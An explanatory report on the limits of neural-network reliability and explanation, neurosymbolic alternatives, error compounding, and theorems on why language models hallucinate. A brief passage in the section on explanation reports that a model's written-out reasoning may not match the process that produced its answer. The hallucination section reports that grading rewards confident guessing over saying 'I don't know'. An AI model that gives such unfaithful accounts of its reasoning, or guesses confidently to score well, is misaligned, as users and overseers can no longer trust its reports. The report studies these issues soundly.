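# Can neural networks and generative models be trusted with verifiable confidence? Limits of reliability and explanation, and what symbolic components add

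## What do reliability, explanation and verifiable confidence mean?

A neural network is a computer program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Neural networks translate text, recognise speech and interpret images, and those called large language models write prose and software. They also make mistakes, and it is often hard to predict where. Critics conclude that such systems can neither guarantee their outputs nor explain them, and some want to add symbolic components such as logic, explicit rules, solvers and proof checkers. Whether they are right depends largely on what "reliable", "explain" and "guarantee" mean.

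### How a network turns examples into answers

A neural network is a long formula. It takes in numbers (such as the brightness of pixels or codes for words), multiplies them by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the products, passes the sums through a simple curve, and repeats this over many layers. At first the weights are random, so the output is useless. The training program runs an example through the network and measures how far the output is from the right answer, which is called the loss. It then uses calculus to find which way each weight should move to shrink the loss, and moves every weight a small step in that direction. It repeats this with more examples, often many millions of times.

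Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, says in *Neurosymbolic AI*, a news article in Communications of the ACM, that training "basically requires all the modules in the system to be differentiable". A differentiable output changes smoothly as the network's weights change. A bare yes or no stays the same and then jumps, so training can't use it to work out how to adjust the weights. A network that must choose between options therefore gives each one a score, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 for the digits 3, 8 and 5 become about 67%, 24% and 9%. People read these as probabilities, and training does push them that way. But for any input, even a photograph of a cat, the formula gives the three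 digits percentages that add up to 100.

A generative model produces text, images or code by drawing from such probabilities. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines a generative model of sequences as a function that takes the sequence so far and returns a probability for each possible next token, where a token is a unit such as a word or part of a word. The program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it, and runs the network again. Because the draw is random, the same question can produce different answers. Always taking the most likely token removes this randomness, but that token can still be wrong.

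Vafa and colleagues trained models with a very small vocabulary on taxi rides through Manhattan. Each ride was written as a start, a destination and a string of turns ("N", "SW"), and the models learned to predict the next turn. *World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) later examined the internals of one of these models to find out why it sometimes produced turns where there was no street. Most of the illegal turns had causes inside the network, but about 6% happened by chance, when sampling picked an illegal turn even though the model had given such turns less than 0.1% of its probability.

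### Adding two numbers, both ways

To add 478 and 256 by the schoolbook procedure, we start with the rightmost digits. Adding 8 and 6 gives 14, so we write 4 and carry 1. Then 7 + 5 + 1 is 13, so we write 3 and carry 1. Finally, 4 + 2 + 1 is 7, which makes the answer 734. A program that works this way is a symbolic system, meaning that it manipulates explicit symbols, here digits and a carry, by stated rules.

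The procedure only ever meets 200 cases, since each column holds one of ten digits above, one of ten below, and a carry of 0 or 1. A short argument then covers numbers of every length. Suppose that after k columns the digits on the paper, plus the carry times 10^k, equal the sum of what stands in the last k columns of the two numbers. The next column adds two digits and the carry, which comes to 19 at most; the procedure writes the units and passes on the ten, if there is one, so the equality still holds after k + 1 columns. It holds at the start, when the paper is blank, and therefore it holds at the end. Nobody has to try the procedure on thousand-digit numbers to be sure of it. (A typing error in the program would lie outside the proof, and so would a wrong number at the input.)

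A neural network is trained to add on example sums with their answers. In the addition task of *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization* (2026), each example is a pair of whole numbers of up to ten digits, and the target is their exact decimal sum. An answer counts as correct only if every digit matches, and the test pairs are not used in training. There are 10^20 possible pairs, so training covers only a tiny fraction of them. The examples include no rules about columns or carries. Even if training succeeds, it remains open for which inputs the weights produce the right digits.

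d'Avila Garcez and Lamb (2020), in *Neurosymbolic AI*, describe the contrast as one of representation. In most symbolic systems each concept has its own identifier, while a network spreads a concept over a vector of continuous values. Their view is that once one knows a network is computing a sum, one would rather have the calculation exact and valid for any number, which is easy to achieve with symbols.

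Some neural networks can now do arithmetic on numbers much longer than those they trained on. *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* (2023) reported no case of a model working beyond the number of digits it had trained on (a transformer is the network design behind today's language models). In *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly* (Zhou, Alon and colleagues, 2024), models trained on sums of up to 40 digits got more than 98% of 100-digit sums right in the best run, and the models in *Position Coupling* (2024) went from 30 digits to 200. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) reports a learned multiplier with 321 weights that trained on numbers of 2 to 6 bits and made no error at any tested length up to 4,096 bits. All these results come from tests, so they don't establish that a network will be right on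 problems nobody has tried.

A neurosymbolic system combines neural networks with symbolic components. For example, a network might read two handwritten digits from a photograph, and a written procedure might add them. The procedure correctly adds the digits it receives, but if the network misreads a 1 as a 7, the system's answer will be wrong.

In this report, "data-centric" describes a model whose behaviour comes from examples. Elsewhere, including in work by Zhou and colleagues, "data-centric AI" means improving the training data while leaving the model unchanged. "Symbolic" does not have to mean handwritten, since d'Avila Garcez and Lamb point to a body of work on programs that learn explicit rules from data.

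### Accuracy, consistency, confidence and guarantee

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) defines an AI system as reliable if there is evidence that it keeps doing its intended job for a length of time and under conditions of use specified in advance. In everyday talk, people use the word more loosely to cover four different properties, and they tend to assume that an accurate system also has the other three.

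Accuracy is the share of right answers over some set of inputs.

Consistency is the degree to which a system gets the same result each time it repeats a task. To measure it, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, run each task several times, take the success rate p for that task, compute (2p − 1)², and average over the tasks. Suppose two assistants each succeed 80% of the time on a set of ten tasks. Assistant A always succeeds on eight of them and always fails on the other two, which gives a consistency of 1. Assistant B succeeds four times out of five on every task and scores 0.36. Users of A can learn which two tasks not to give it, but users of B can't do the same because it fails equally often on every task. A system should also handle rewordings, such as "end my plan" for "cancel my subscription", which Rabanser and colleagues measure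 separately as a form of robustness. Neither property makes an answer right; for example, an adder that always returns 5 for 2 + 2 is perfectly consistent.

A stated confidence is a number given with the answer, either as a softmax probability or in a phrase such as "I am 90% sure". It is useful if it is calibrated, meaning that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. But the same weights produce both the number and the answer. Jha notes in his lecture slides on the subject that models can give wrong answers with high softmax values when inputs are unlike the training data.

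A guarantee is a statement about behaviour that follows from stated assumptions, by proof or by a valid statistical argument. The argument about columns and carries provides such a guarantee.

High accuracy does not guarantee that a particular answer is right. Suppose a network adds whole numbers from 0 to 99, which makes 10,000 ordered pairs, and gets every pair right except the 100 in which both numbers are the same. It is 99% accurate, but it will get 37 + 37 wrong every time, and it may well attach 99% confidence to the wrong answer. Someone who uses it only to double numbers will never see a correct result. The 99% is the chance of a right answer for a pair picked at random from the 10,000. It does not establish that the answer for any particular pair is right, because it does not show which 100 pairs fail.

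Real networks have scored well on random tests while failing on rare, structured inputs. Price, Zaremba and Sutskever (2016), in *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU*, studied a network that could add numbers far longer than those in its training and got more than 99% of random sums right. Its failures clustered on sums where a carry has to travel through many columns. In random binary numbers, a bit is carried k times in a row with probability 2^−k, so a run of 20 occurs about once in a million sums and random tests rarely include one. For decimal addition, they trained the same model from 1,121 random starting points. In 94% of the resulting models, the error rate passed one half once the carry ran 7 to 9 digits; the best model lasted to 112 digits. *Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents* (2025) reports that, after training on binary numbers of up to 20 digits,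 the Neural GPU could add random numbers of 2,000 digits or more, but was dependable on highly structured numbers only up to about 20 digits.

This hazard is called distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained or tested on and the data it encounters in use. Vafa and colleagues measured its effect on the taxi models by adding detours. At each turn, they replaced the model's choice with a random legal one at a fixed probability, as a road closure might. A model trained on shortest routes produced 99% valid routes with no detours, 69% with a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, and 8% with a 10% chance. A larger model trained on random routes still produced 97% valid routes when half its turns were overridden, presumably because its training data included many unusual positions. Good scores on familiar data also don't show which models will cope with unfamiliar data.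 Zhou and colleagues trained ten copies of a model to add numbers, varying only the random starting weights. All ten were perfect on the lengths they had trained on, but their results varied widely on longer numbers.

A guarantee also needs a specification, which is a precise statement of what a system must or must not do. The specification for addition is that for every pair a and b, the output is a + b. The computer scientist Swarat Chaudhuri gives another example in the article from Communications of the ACM, that money which leaves one bank account must always appear in another. Formal verification, which proves that a system meets its specification for every allowed input, can start from statements like these. Nobody has a complete specification for "summarise this letter well", and mathematics cannot supply the missing part.

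### What counts as an explanation

The working in the written procedure ("write 4, carry 1") explains the answer because it is the process that produced it. Anyone who doubts the result can check the working and find the faulty step. Such an explanation is faithful, meaning that it describes what actually determined the output. A language model can, on request, produce a plausible account of how one might have reached the same answer, but plausibility doesn't make the account faithful. Pan and colleagues warn that the reasoning a model writes out may be unsound, or may not match the process behind its conclusion, even when the final answer is correct.

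*Recent Advances in Neural Program Synthesis* (2018) observed that in the Neural GPU, a network that learns to add, one cannot simply point to a set of weights and say that they do the carrying. Researchers have since learned more about how models add. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes a finding by Feucht and colleagues that the language model Llama-3.1-8B uses the same base-10 mechanism for ordinary sums and for questions such as which month comes six months after August. The paper treats this as a reason to trust the model on unseen sums, to the extent that the mechanism continues to control the output.

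That condition is important. A system can fail even when we have a good explanation of it, and it can be dependable without anyone understanding it. Beckmann and colleagues found a highly faithful street map inside their taxi model and showed that the model used it, but the model still left the street grid on 8.5% of the rides in one demanding test because it sometimes lost track of its position on the map.

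### The four parts of verifiable confidence

From here on, verifiable confidence means a quantified claim about a system's behaviour, with its assumptions, the evidence for it, and a way for an independent party to check that evidence. Pan and colleagues similarly require any reliability claim to define failure, specify the conditions of use (the "operational envelope"), and include documented evidence. The definition here adds the independent check, which matters most when the party making the claim also sells the system.

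Two recent adders have all four parts, although both began as trained networks. *NCPU* (Zhechev and Walas, 2026) trained small networks to add 8-bit numbers and then ran them on every possible pair. *Differentiable Exact Learning* (Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion, 2026) trained networks on step-by-step traces of schoolbook arithmetic, extracted a compact table of rules from the weights, and proved that the table carries out the schoolbook method.

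| | A bare test score | 8-bit adder (Zhechev and Walas) | Extracted rules (Papazov and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | 99% of sums are right | All but 7 of 65,536 sums are right | Every sum is right, at any length |
| Assumptions | Future sums resemble the test sums (often left unsaid) | One reads the answer after 128 update steps | The computer executes the rules as written |
| Evidence | A sample | A run over every pair | A proof |
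| Independent check | Possible only with access to the model and the test | Rerun the public code | Run the public proof checker |

The claim in the last column applies to the extracted rules. To extend it to the network they came from, Papazov and colleagues need further assumptions about the network's numerical stability, which they support with experiments but do not prove. An exhaustive run is also feasible only for small inputs. Two 8-bit numbers make 65,536 pairs, but two 64-bit numbers make about 3 × 10^38, too many for any computer to check.

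Assumptions can also fail after the evidence has been collected. Zhechev and Walas ran four of their adders past the 128 steps used in training, and by step 256 the accuracy of three had fallen to between 2% and 69%, although neither the weights nor the sums had changed. Pan and colleagues' rule for deployed systems is to retest the affected parts whenever the model, the prompt, a tool or the surrounding workflow changes, because the old evidence may no longer hold.

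## Why do critics say that data-centric models cannot be reliable or explain themselves?

Critics of data-centric models doubt that repeated testing will ever give verifiable confidence in them, and many recommend neurosymbolic systems instead. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, backed this view in June 2022 when it invited proposals for a programme called Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR). Researchers and policy analysts have since made similar arguments in several papers. Their combined argument has five premises and a conclusion.

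1. A learned model has no guarantee on inputs that differ from its training data. Velasquez, Bhatt and colleagues (2025), in *Neurosymbolic AI as an antithesis to scaling laws*, write that a model with no knowledge of what produced its data stays "bound by the distribution of the training data".
2. A network computes probabilities, so its outputs may break known constraints. Belle and Marcus (2026), in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, call this a serious concern in safety-critical uses.
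3. People cannot follow how the network reaches its outputs. DARPA (2022) said that data-driven learning lacks transparency and interpretability.
4. Better benchmark scores do not amount to guarantees. Carchidi (2026), in *Making Machine Learning Safe for the World*, builds a report for the New Lines Institute, a US policy think tank, around this point.
5. Symbolic rules are exact, and people can inspect them. d'Avila Garcez (2025), in *Neurosymbolic AI: towards sound reasoning and causal learning and the road to AGI*, argues that a chain of rules applies consistently over any number of steps.
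6. Trustworthy systems therefore need both learning and symbols.

### Unfamiliar inputs and broken rules

Training adjusts a network's weights only to reduce the loss on the training examples, so it does little to determine how the network behaves on inputs very different from all of them. The US National Academies' committee report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) gives an example from drone racing. A drone that had learned by trial and error beat the Swiss champion by half a second, but human champions easily beat such drones on a slightly altered track.

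Engineers normally write a specification for each component, but for a learned component, the training examples serve as the specification. The National Academies point out that trusting the component therefore means assuming that the examples cover every important way inputs can vary, which nobody can check before deployment. This point supports the first premise, but it doesn't show how often a model will fail on unfamiliar inputs. The larger taxi model, for instance, performed well on detours that were absent from its training data.

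The second premise follows from the softmax formula. Since e raised to any power is positive, an option that breaks a rule always has some probability. If a model has a one-in-a-million chance of making an illegal bank transfer, a bank that uses it for ten million transfers should expect about ten illegal ones.

One way to bring in the rule is to add a penalty to the loss whenever the network breaks it during training. Belle and Marcus, who favour hybrids, admit that the network may still break the rule afterwards. The other way is to enforce the rule while the model produces its output, for example by setting the probability of every forbidden token to zero. Velasquez and colleagues describe Ctrl-G, a system that steers a language model towards text that satisfies stated logical constraints. Of all the premises, this one supports adding symbols most directly, although it only helps with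 constraints that somebody can write down.

### Opacity and benchmark scores

Opacity makes faults hard to repair as well as to explain. A programmer can fix a mistake in a written procedure by correcting the faulty line. DARPA notes on its *ANSR* programme page that the only repair for a state-of-the-art learned model is retraining, which may not remove the defect. Engineers can add a monitor that switches to a safe fallback when the model misbehaves, but a drone that keeps switching to the fallback will not finish its mission.

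Sheth, Roy and Gaur (*Neurosymbolic AI - Why, What, and How*, 2023) add that the usual explanation methods, such as maps of the pixels that influenced an output, help developers more than users. They prefer explicit knowledge structures, which leave a trail an auditor can follow. At the end of 2024, the National Academies judged that the size of the largest models had so far made it virtually impossible to trace their outputs to causes. This is too sweeping if it means that nobody can explain any part of such a model, since researchers have traced particular mechanisms, including the one Llama uses for addition.

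Carchidi illustrates the gap between scores and guarantees with tests by a group at Arizona State University. The task, Blocksworld, is to plan moves that stack blocks in a required order. GPT-4 solved about 35% of the problems. In 2024, OpenAI's o1-preview solved 97.8%, but only 23.63% of larger problems that needed at least 20 moves. Fast Downward, a conventional symbolic planner, solved every problem in both sets.

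Newer models have replaced both language models, so these percentages are out of date, but they still show that a score on short problems can be a poor guide to performance on long ones. The planner's algorithm guarantees its answers regardless of which problems the researchers picked. However, someone first had to give the planner an exact description of the blocks and the legal moves.

The National Academies compare image classifiers with a common requirement for safety-critical systems, an error rate of one in a billion. The best classifier they cite labels 97% of pictures correctly on ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition, so its error rate is 30 million times too high. The comparison is rough, because mislabeling a photograph is less serious than causing a crash, but better training is unlikely to close a gap of that size soon. The committee concludes that existing machine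 learning methods can't close it alone.

### How strongly do the critics believe in hybrids?

The fifth premise is true of rules taken by themselves. But Carchidi, like DARPA, accepts that symbolic systems give guarantees only in narrow, well-defined domains and break down outside them. He recalls that DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative of 1983 to 1993 relied heavily on symbolic systems. Critics in 1984 warned that computers might act inappropriately in situations their designers had not foreseen, which is very close to what people now say about neural networks. Belle and Marcus explain why logic alone disappointed: hardly anyone can write down everything relevant about a real domain, few statements about the world hold without exception, and logic works poorly with data from cameras and other sensors.

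The conclusion therefore also requires that the rules remain useful even when a network supplies their inputs and sometimes gets those inputs wrong. Belle and Marcus concede that networks in hybrid systems can learn something the designer did not intend.

| | Position on hybrids | Concession |
|---|---|---|
| DARPA | "Posits" that they will generalise to new situations and provide evidence for trust | Symbolic systems alone cope badly with real-world uncertainty |
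| Velasquez and colleagues | They will need less data, computing power and energy | Scale and symbols complement each other |
| d'Avila Garcez | They can address the unreliability of current AI | There are "no guarantees" of a better match to the real world, and extracting knowledge from large language models may be impossible |
| Belle and Marcus | They are "likely necessary" for progress | They are "not sufficient" |
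| Carchidi | They are the most suitable candidate, and the US should invest $1.5 billion in them over five years | Failures do not make current models useless |
| National Academies | The remedy is safeguards around the learned component, such as radar for when the camera fails | Machine learning matches or exceeds people in many tasks |

The National Academies accept most of the critics' account of the problem but recommend a different solution. Radar, fault detectors and a component that outputs an estimate of its own uncertainty can all reduce risk without symbolic reasoning. This weakens the claim that we must adopt hybrids if we accept the first five premises.

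These six verdicts are also not all independent of one another. Sandeep Neema, who managed ANSR when it began, co-wrote the paper by Velasquez and colleagues, and Carchidi relies on both the National Academies and earlier work by Marcus.

The claim that hybrids are needed also depends on what counts as a hybrid. Belle and Marcus describe language models that run code as neurosymbolic, though they leave open whether a Python interpreter counts in the same way as a logic solver. D'Avila Garcez says that a model that writes a program and has it executed becomes neurosymbolic once symbolic manipulation is part of the system. Under such a broad definition, many commercial assistants are already hybrids, so engineers cannot use the claim to decide what to build.

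### Do errors build up with every step?

Another argument concerns long outputs. LeCun has made it since 2023 under the slogan "Auto-Regressive LLMs are doomed". An autoregressive model produces each token from the tokens before it. PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* gives the version on his 2025 slides. If each token has probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, and errors are independent, then an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)^n.

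If a system gets each step right 99% of the time, the chance that two steps both succeed is 0.99 × 0.99, or about 98%. The chance that every step succeeds falls to about 90% for 10 steps, 37% for 100 steps, and one in 23,000 for 1,000 steps.

Miranda (2026) accepts the algebra in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* but questions its three assumptions: that the error rate is constant, that errors are independent, and that the model can never recover from an error. Sawtell-Rickson (2025) reports in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* that LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview.

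In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn, the model received a word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The task required no outside knowledge or planning. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time, but by turn 15 even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs.

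The researchers then replaced the models' earlier answers with invented ones and varied how many were wrong. The more errors a model's history contained, the more often it got the hundredth turn wrong. So errors were not independent, and this made these models less reliable than the formula suggests. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) offers a simple equation for this effect. The failure rate at step t is roughly q(1 + c)^(t−1), where q is the failure rate with a clean history and c is the influence of past errors. With q at 1% and c at 0.01, the rate at step 100 would be about 2.7%. These values are illustrative, since the paper doesn't fit the equation to data.

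By contrast, the Qwen3 "thinking" models, which write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, were just as accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer in their history was wrong. In a harder test, Sinha and colleagues looked for the longest sum that each model could do in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120 steps, Claude-4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. Under LeCun's formula, the GPT-5 result implies an error rate of about one in 10,000 per step. The task is artificial, and the researchers warn that success on it does not establish success on long real-world jobs.

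The arithmetic can change a lot if a system can recover from its mistakes. Miranda proposes a model with two states, on track and off track. Suppose a system on track has a 1% chance of going wrong at each step, and a system off track has a 20% chance of noticing and repairing the mistake. After many steps, it will be on track 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.01) of the time, or about 95%. The original formula, which assumes no recovery, gives 37% at step 100. The 20% figure is invented, and Miranda has proposed comparing the model with real systems but has not reported results.

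Whether a mistake can be repaired depends on the task. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) assumes that later tokens never undo an earlier error, which is reasonable for a letter sent as soon as the model writes it, but less reasonable for rough working that the model corrects before it answers. Repairing an error also requires detecting it, and Sinha and colleagues found that simply prompting ordinary models to check their own answers did not fully solve the problem. Miranda's example of a dependable way to detect errors is the checker in Lean, a proof assistant that mechanically accepts or rejects each step. The checker is a symbolic component, so this reply to LeCun partly supports the case for hybrids.

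Even when errors accumulate, they need not follow LeCun's formula. *A Model of Errors in Transformers* (Raju and Netrapalli, 2026) proposes that small inaccuracies in attention, the mechanism by which a transformer draws on earlier tokens, add up until they push the output to a wrong token. The paper's formula has two adjustable numbers and closely matched the accuracy of three models on many repetitive tasks, with some deviations. Belle and Marcus cite an Apple study of failures on long puzzles as evidence that language models can't reason reliably. But Raju and Netrapalli, like Sinha and colleagues, think such failures can come from mistakes in carrying out a method the model already has.

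D'Avila Garcez believes that discrete rules stop errors from accumulating, because applying a rule exactly adds no error however long the chain of reasoning. But the rules themselves may be wrong, especially if a program extracted them from a network. If each of 100 rules has an independent 1% chance of being false, the chance that all of them are true is about 37%.

LeCun doesn't conclude that AI needs symbols either. He told an audience at Brown University (2026) that systems need world models, which predict what will happen after an action, and he wants them to learn from video and other sensory data. Someone could accept all of his criticism of language models and still prefer a system that learns nearly everything.

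### Will scale and training be enough?

Many people who build these models expect errors to become rare enough without a change of approach. Velasquez and colleagues trace this view to Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson", the observation that general methods that exploit more computing power have repeatedly outperformed methods built on human knowledge of a domain. If that pattern continues, expert-written rules may help for a while but later limit progress.

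The compounding formula lends this view some support. Sinha and colleagues use it to calculate how long a task a model can complete with a given chance of success. At 99% accuracy per step, the chance falls to one half after about 69 steps, and at 99.9% it does so after about 693. An improvement of less than one percentage point, which would look trivial on a test of single steps, makes the feasible task ten times longer. They also found that larger models lasted for more turns, although size alone did not stop past errors from causing new ones.

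Forecasts that scale would solve the problem by a particular date have done less well. Carchidi recalls that Mustafa Suleyman, now head of Microsoft AI, predicted in 2023 that hallucinations would be "largely eliminated by 2025". In November 2025, Google's chief executive Sundar Pichai was still warning people not to trust AI output blindly. Missed dates don't prove that the error rate will stop falling. But the formula implies that any fixed error rate above zero becomes a problem in a long enough task.

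Defenders can also point out that human experts offer no proofs. A surgeon can't prove that the next operation will go well, but patients accept this because surgeons are trained, examined and have track records, and because patients can seek a second opinion. It would be strange to demand a proof from a machine that performs better than the surgeon under the same conditions.

I think this is a good reply to anyone who insists on proof for every use, but it shows less than it seems to because it holds only "under the same conditions". In the drone race, the human pilots had no proof either, but they coped with the new track. Also, when thousands of hospitals use copies of one model, they share its mistakes, whereas thousands of surgeons make many different ones. A machine's track record therefore has to cover the conditions in which people will use it.

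### Having no guarantee is different from being unreliable

Carchidi writes that complex models "do not provide guarantees on their performance; they are unreliable". The second claim doesn't follow from the first, because a system can work almost every time even when we can't establish that it will. Zhechev and Walas tested their 8-bit adder on every pair of numbers and found 7 errors in 65,536 sums. The adder was just as accurate before the test, when nobody could have guaranteed its accuracy.

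One problem is that Carchidi uses "guarantee" to mean performance reliable enough to need no regular human oversight. He says that cars offer guarantees because most of them don't blow up unexpectedly. That claim is about how cars perform, and engineering and long experience support it. A learned model could in principle earn trust in the same way. If "guarantee" means proof, the first four premises give good reasons to think that an ordinary trained model lacks one, but they don't show how often it fails. If it means a good enough record, we can only find out whether a model has one by measuring its performance.

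Symbolic planners have limits too. Fast Downward's guarantee covers only the problem as described, so a robot that follows its plan will still drop a block if the description puts the block in the wrong place.

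## Do theorems show that generative models must err?

A model without a guarantee may still be right almost every time, so a proof that every model must sometimes be wrong would be a stronger objection than the lack of a guarantee. Since 2023, several papers have offered such proofs about hallucinations, the plausible but false statements that generative models produce. Their results depend on their assumptions, especially whether the model may answer "I don't know".

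### Facts that appear only once

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) considers sentences like "Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria for lunch last Tuesday". No rule lets a reader work out whether this is true. People do write such sentences, so a model that predicts text well should give them some probability. That's useful in a phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" after "tuna". But if a program makes up the whole sentence, the sentence will almost certainly be false.

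The proof assumes a simplified setting. Each training document contains at most one such fact, every fact is true, the documents are independent draws from one source, and the model writes without a prompt. Possible false statements far outnumber true ones. Given the training data, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true.

The model must also be calibrated, in a special sense. All the statements to which it gives the same probability must together make up the same share of real text as of the model's output. A model that only repeated its training data would fail this test, because new facts would make up 0% of its output but some share of real text.

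To estimate that share, Kalai and Vempala use a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If we set aside one training statement at random, it will be missing from the rest only if it appeared once. The fraction of statements that appear once is therefore a good estimate of the chance that the next statement will be new. If half of all lunch sentences appear once, about half of a calibrated model's lunch sentences must describe lunches absent from its training data. The model has no way to pick out the true ones, so nearly all of that half will be false.

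With n training documents, the following holds for at least 99% of training sets:

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (number of facts / number of possible hallucinations) − 7/√n

The bound is high for facts such as what someone ate for lunch and low for anything that the training data repeats. Books and articles usually appear in many places, so there is no statistical reason for a model to invent references. There is also no statistical reason for it to get sums wrong. Invented references have nevertheless been a notorious problem, so they need another explanation, such as a network with too little capacity to store every title. Kalai and Vempala warn against concluding that hallucination is inevitable.

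Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, found that giving up calibration doesn't help a model avoid hallucinating if the model still innovates, meaning that it produces statements outside its training data. In their setting, every hallucination requires innovation, and innovation leads to hallucination with high probability. More training data alone does not remove the problem.

This result relies heavily on the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. Both 478 + 256 = 734 and 478 + 256 = 735 may be missing from the training data, but a model that has learned to add can tell which is right. The theorem is therefore convincing for facts such as what someone ate for lunch or when their birthday is, but it doesn't cover knowledge that follows from a rule. The setting also defines a fact as anything the source might contain, so for a model trained on Wikipedia,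 a true statement that could never appear there counts as a hallucination.

### From judging statements to producing them

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the argument to errors of every kind, and to models that receive prompts and can answer "I don't know". They compare producing text with an apparently easier task, judging whether a given text is valid. Half of the texts in this test come from error-free training data, and the other half are errors picked uniformly at random. Any language model can take the test. Count a text as "valid" if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The paper then proves that

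err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's output that is wrong, err_iiv is the share of test items it misjudges ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), and |V| is the number of valid texts. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between the total probability the model gives to texts above the threshold and their share of real text.

A model can fail the test by accepting an error or by rejecting a valid text. Each error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test. The model produces any error it accepts with a probability above 1/|E|, so each accepted error adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv.

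Now suppose the model rejects valid texts that make up 10% of real text, and therefore 5% of the test. If δ is zero, 10% of the model's output must also be texts below the threshold. At most |V| of these texts are valid, and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so together they make up at most |V|/|E| of the model's output, and the rest of the 10% must be errors.

To apply this to birthdays, suppose that the training data contains a billion statements of birthdays, and that 200 million of them concern people whose birthday appears only once. The share of facts seen once is 20%. For each person there are 364 wrong dates, and the paper's formula for arbitrary facts becomes

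err ≥ 20% − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where N is the number of training statements. With N at a billion, the two corrections come to about half a percentage point each, so a perfectly calibrated model must give a wrong birthday at least 19% of the time. With only a million statements, the second correction grows to about 12 points and the bound falls below 8%.

Kalai and colleagues also describe a simple algorithm that nearly reaches this limit. It memorises every birthday in the training data and guesses a random date for everyone else, which gives an error rate of about 20%. It is right about people mentioned once and errs only on people the training data never mentions. The facts seen once serve only to estimate how often such people will come up. No algorithm can do much better, because the training data contains nothing about their birthdays, so the proof can treat these dates as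 if they were drawn at random after training.

Some errors come from a model's design rather than from missing facts, and a better design can remove them. A model that sees only the previous two words can't choose between "her mind" and "his mind" after "She lost it and was completely out of", because it can't see "She". If half the prompts begin with "She" and half with "He", it will be wrong at least half the time. The same paper reports that DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 when asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, while DeepSeek-R1, which spells out the word before answering, reliably counted one.

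### Why does the bound apply only to base models?

A base model is a language model after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text. Pretraining tends to make δ small. If the model gave too little total probability to the texts above the threshold, raising that probability would reduce the loss, so training pushes the weights in that direction. Later stages, called post-training, reward other things, such as helpful answers. OpenAI's charts for GPT-4 show good calibration on multiple-choice questions before post-training and worse calibration afterwards.

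Kalai and colleagues therefore say that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. Their counterexample is a system with a calculator and a database of questions and answers. It gives the chemical symbol for gold, works out 3 + 8, and answers "I don't know" to everything it can't look up or calculate. The system never hallucinates as long as the database is correct.

The birthday algorithm can escape the lower bound in the same way. If it says "I don't know" instead of guessing, it answers about 80% of the questions, all correctly. Its output no longer matches the training text, in which every statement gives a date, so δ rises to about 20% and the lower bound disappears. The algorithm is miscalibrated only in the theorem's sense. In the ordinary sense it is perfectly calibrated, because the dates it gives with full confidence are always right. This example shows that accurate confidence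 need not cause falsehoods, although the title of Kalai and Vempala's paper can easily give that impression.

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations persist, even though post-training can remove them, because of the way researchers grade models. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A random guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, so guessing never scores worse than abstaining and scores better on average. Of the ten influential benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave only partial credit.

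*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the later version of the paper, published in Nature, gives an example from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost everything and was wrong more than three quarters of the time, yet it scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which abstained more and made far fewer errors.

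"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, so answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above t. If t is 75%, the penalty is 3 points. Answering would then earn an average of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points for a model with a 60% chance of being right, and 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points for one with an 80% chance.

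They tried this with four models from different companies, using a simple method to reduce errors in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. Under ordinary grading, the method cut errors but lowered every model's accuracy, with GPT-5's falling from 49% to 42%. When the question included a stated penalty of one point, the same method raised GPT-5's score from 0.18 to 0.30, and the other three models' scores also rose.

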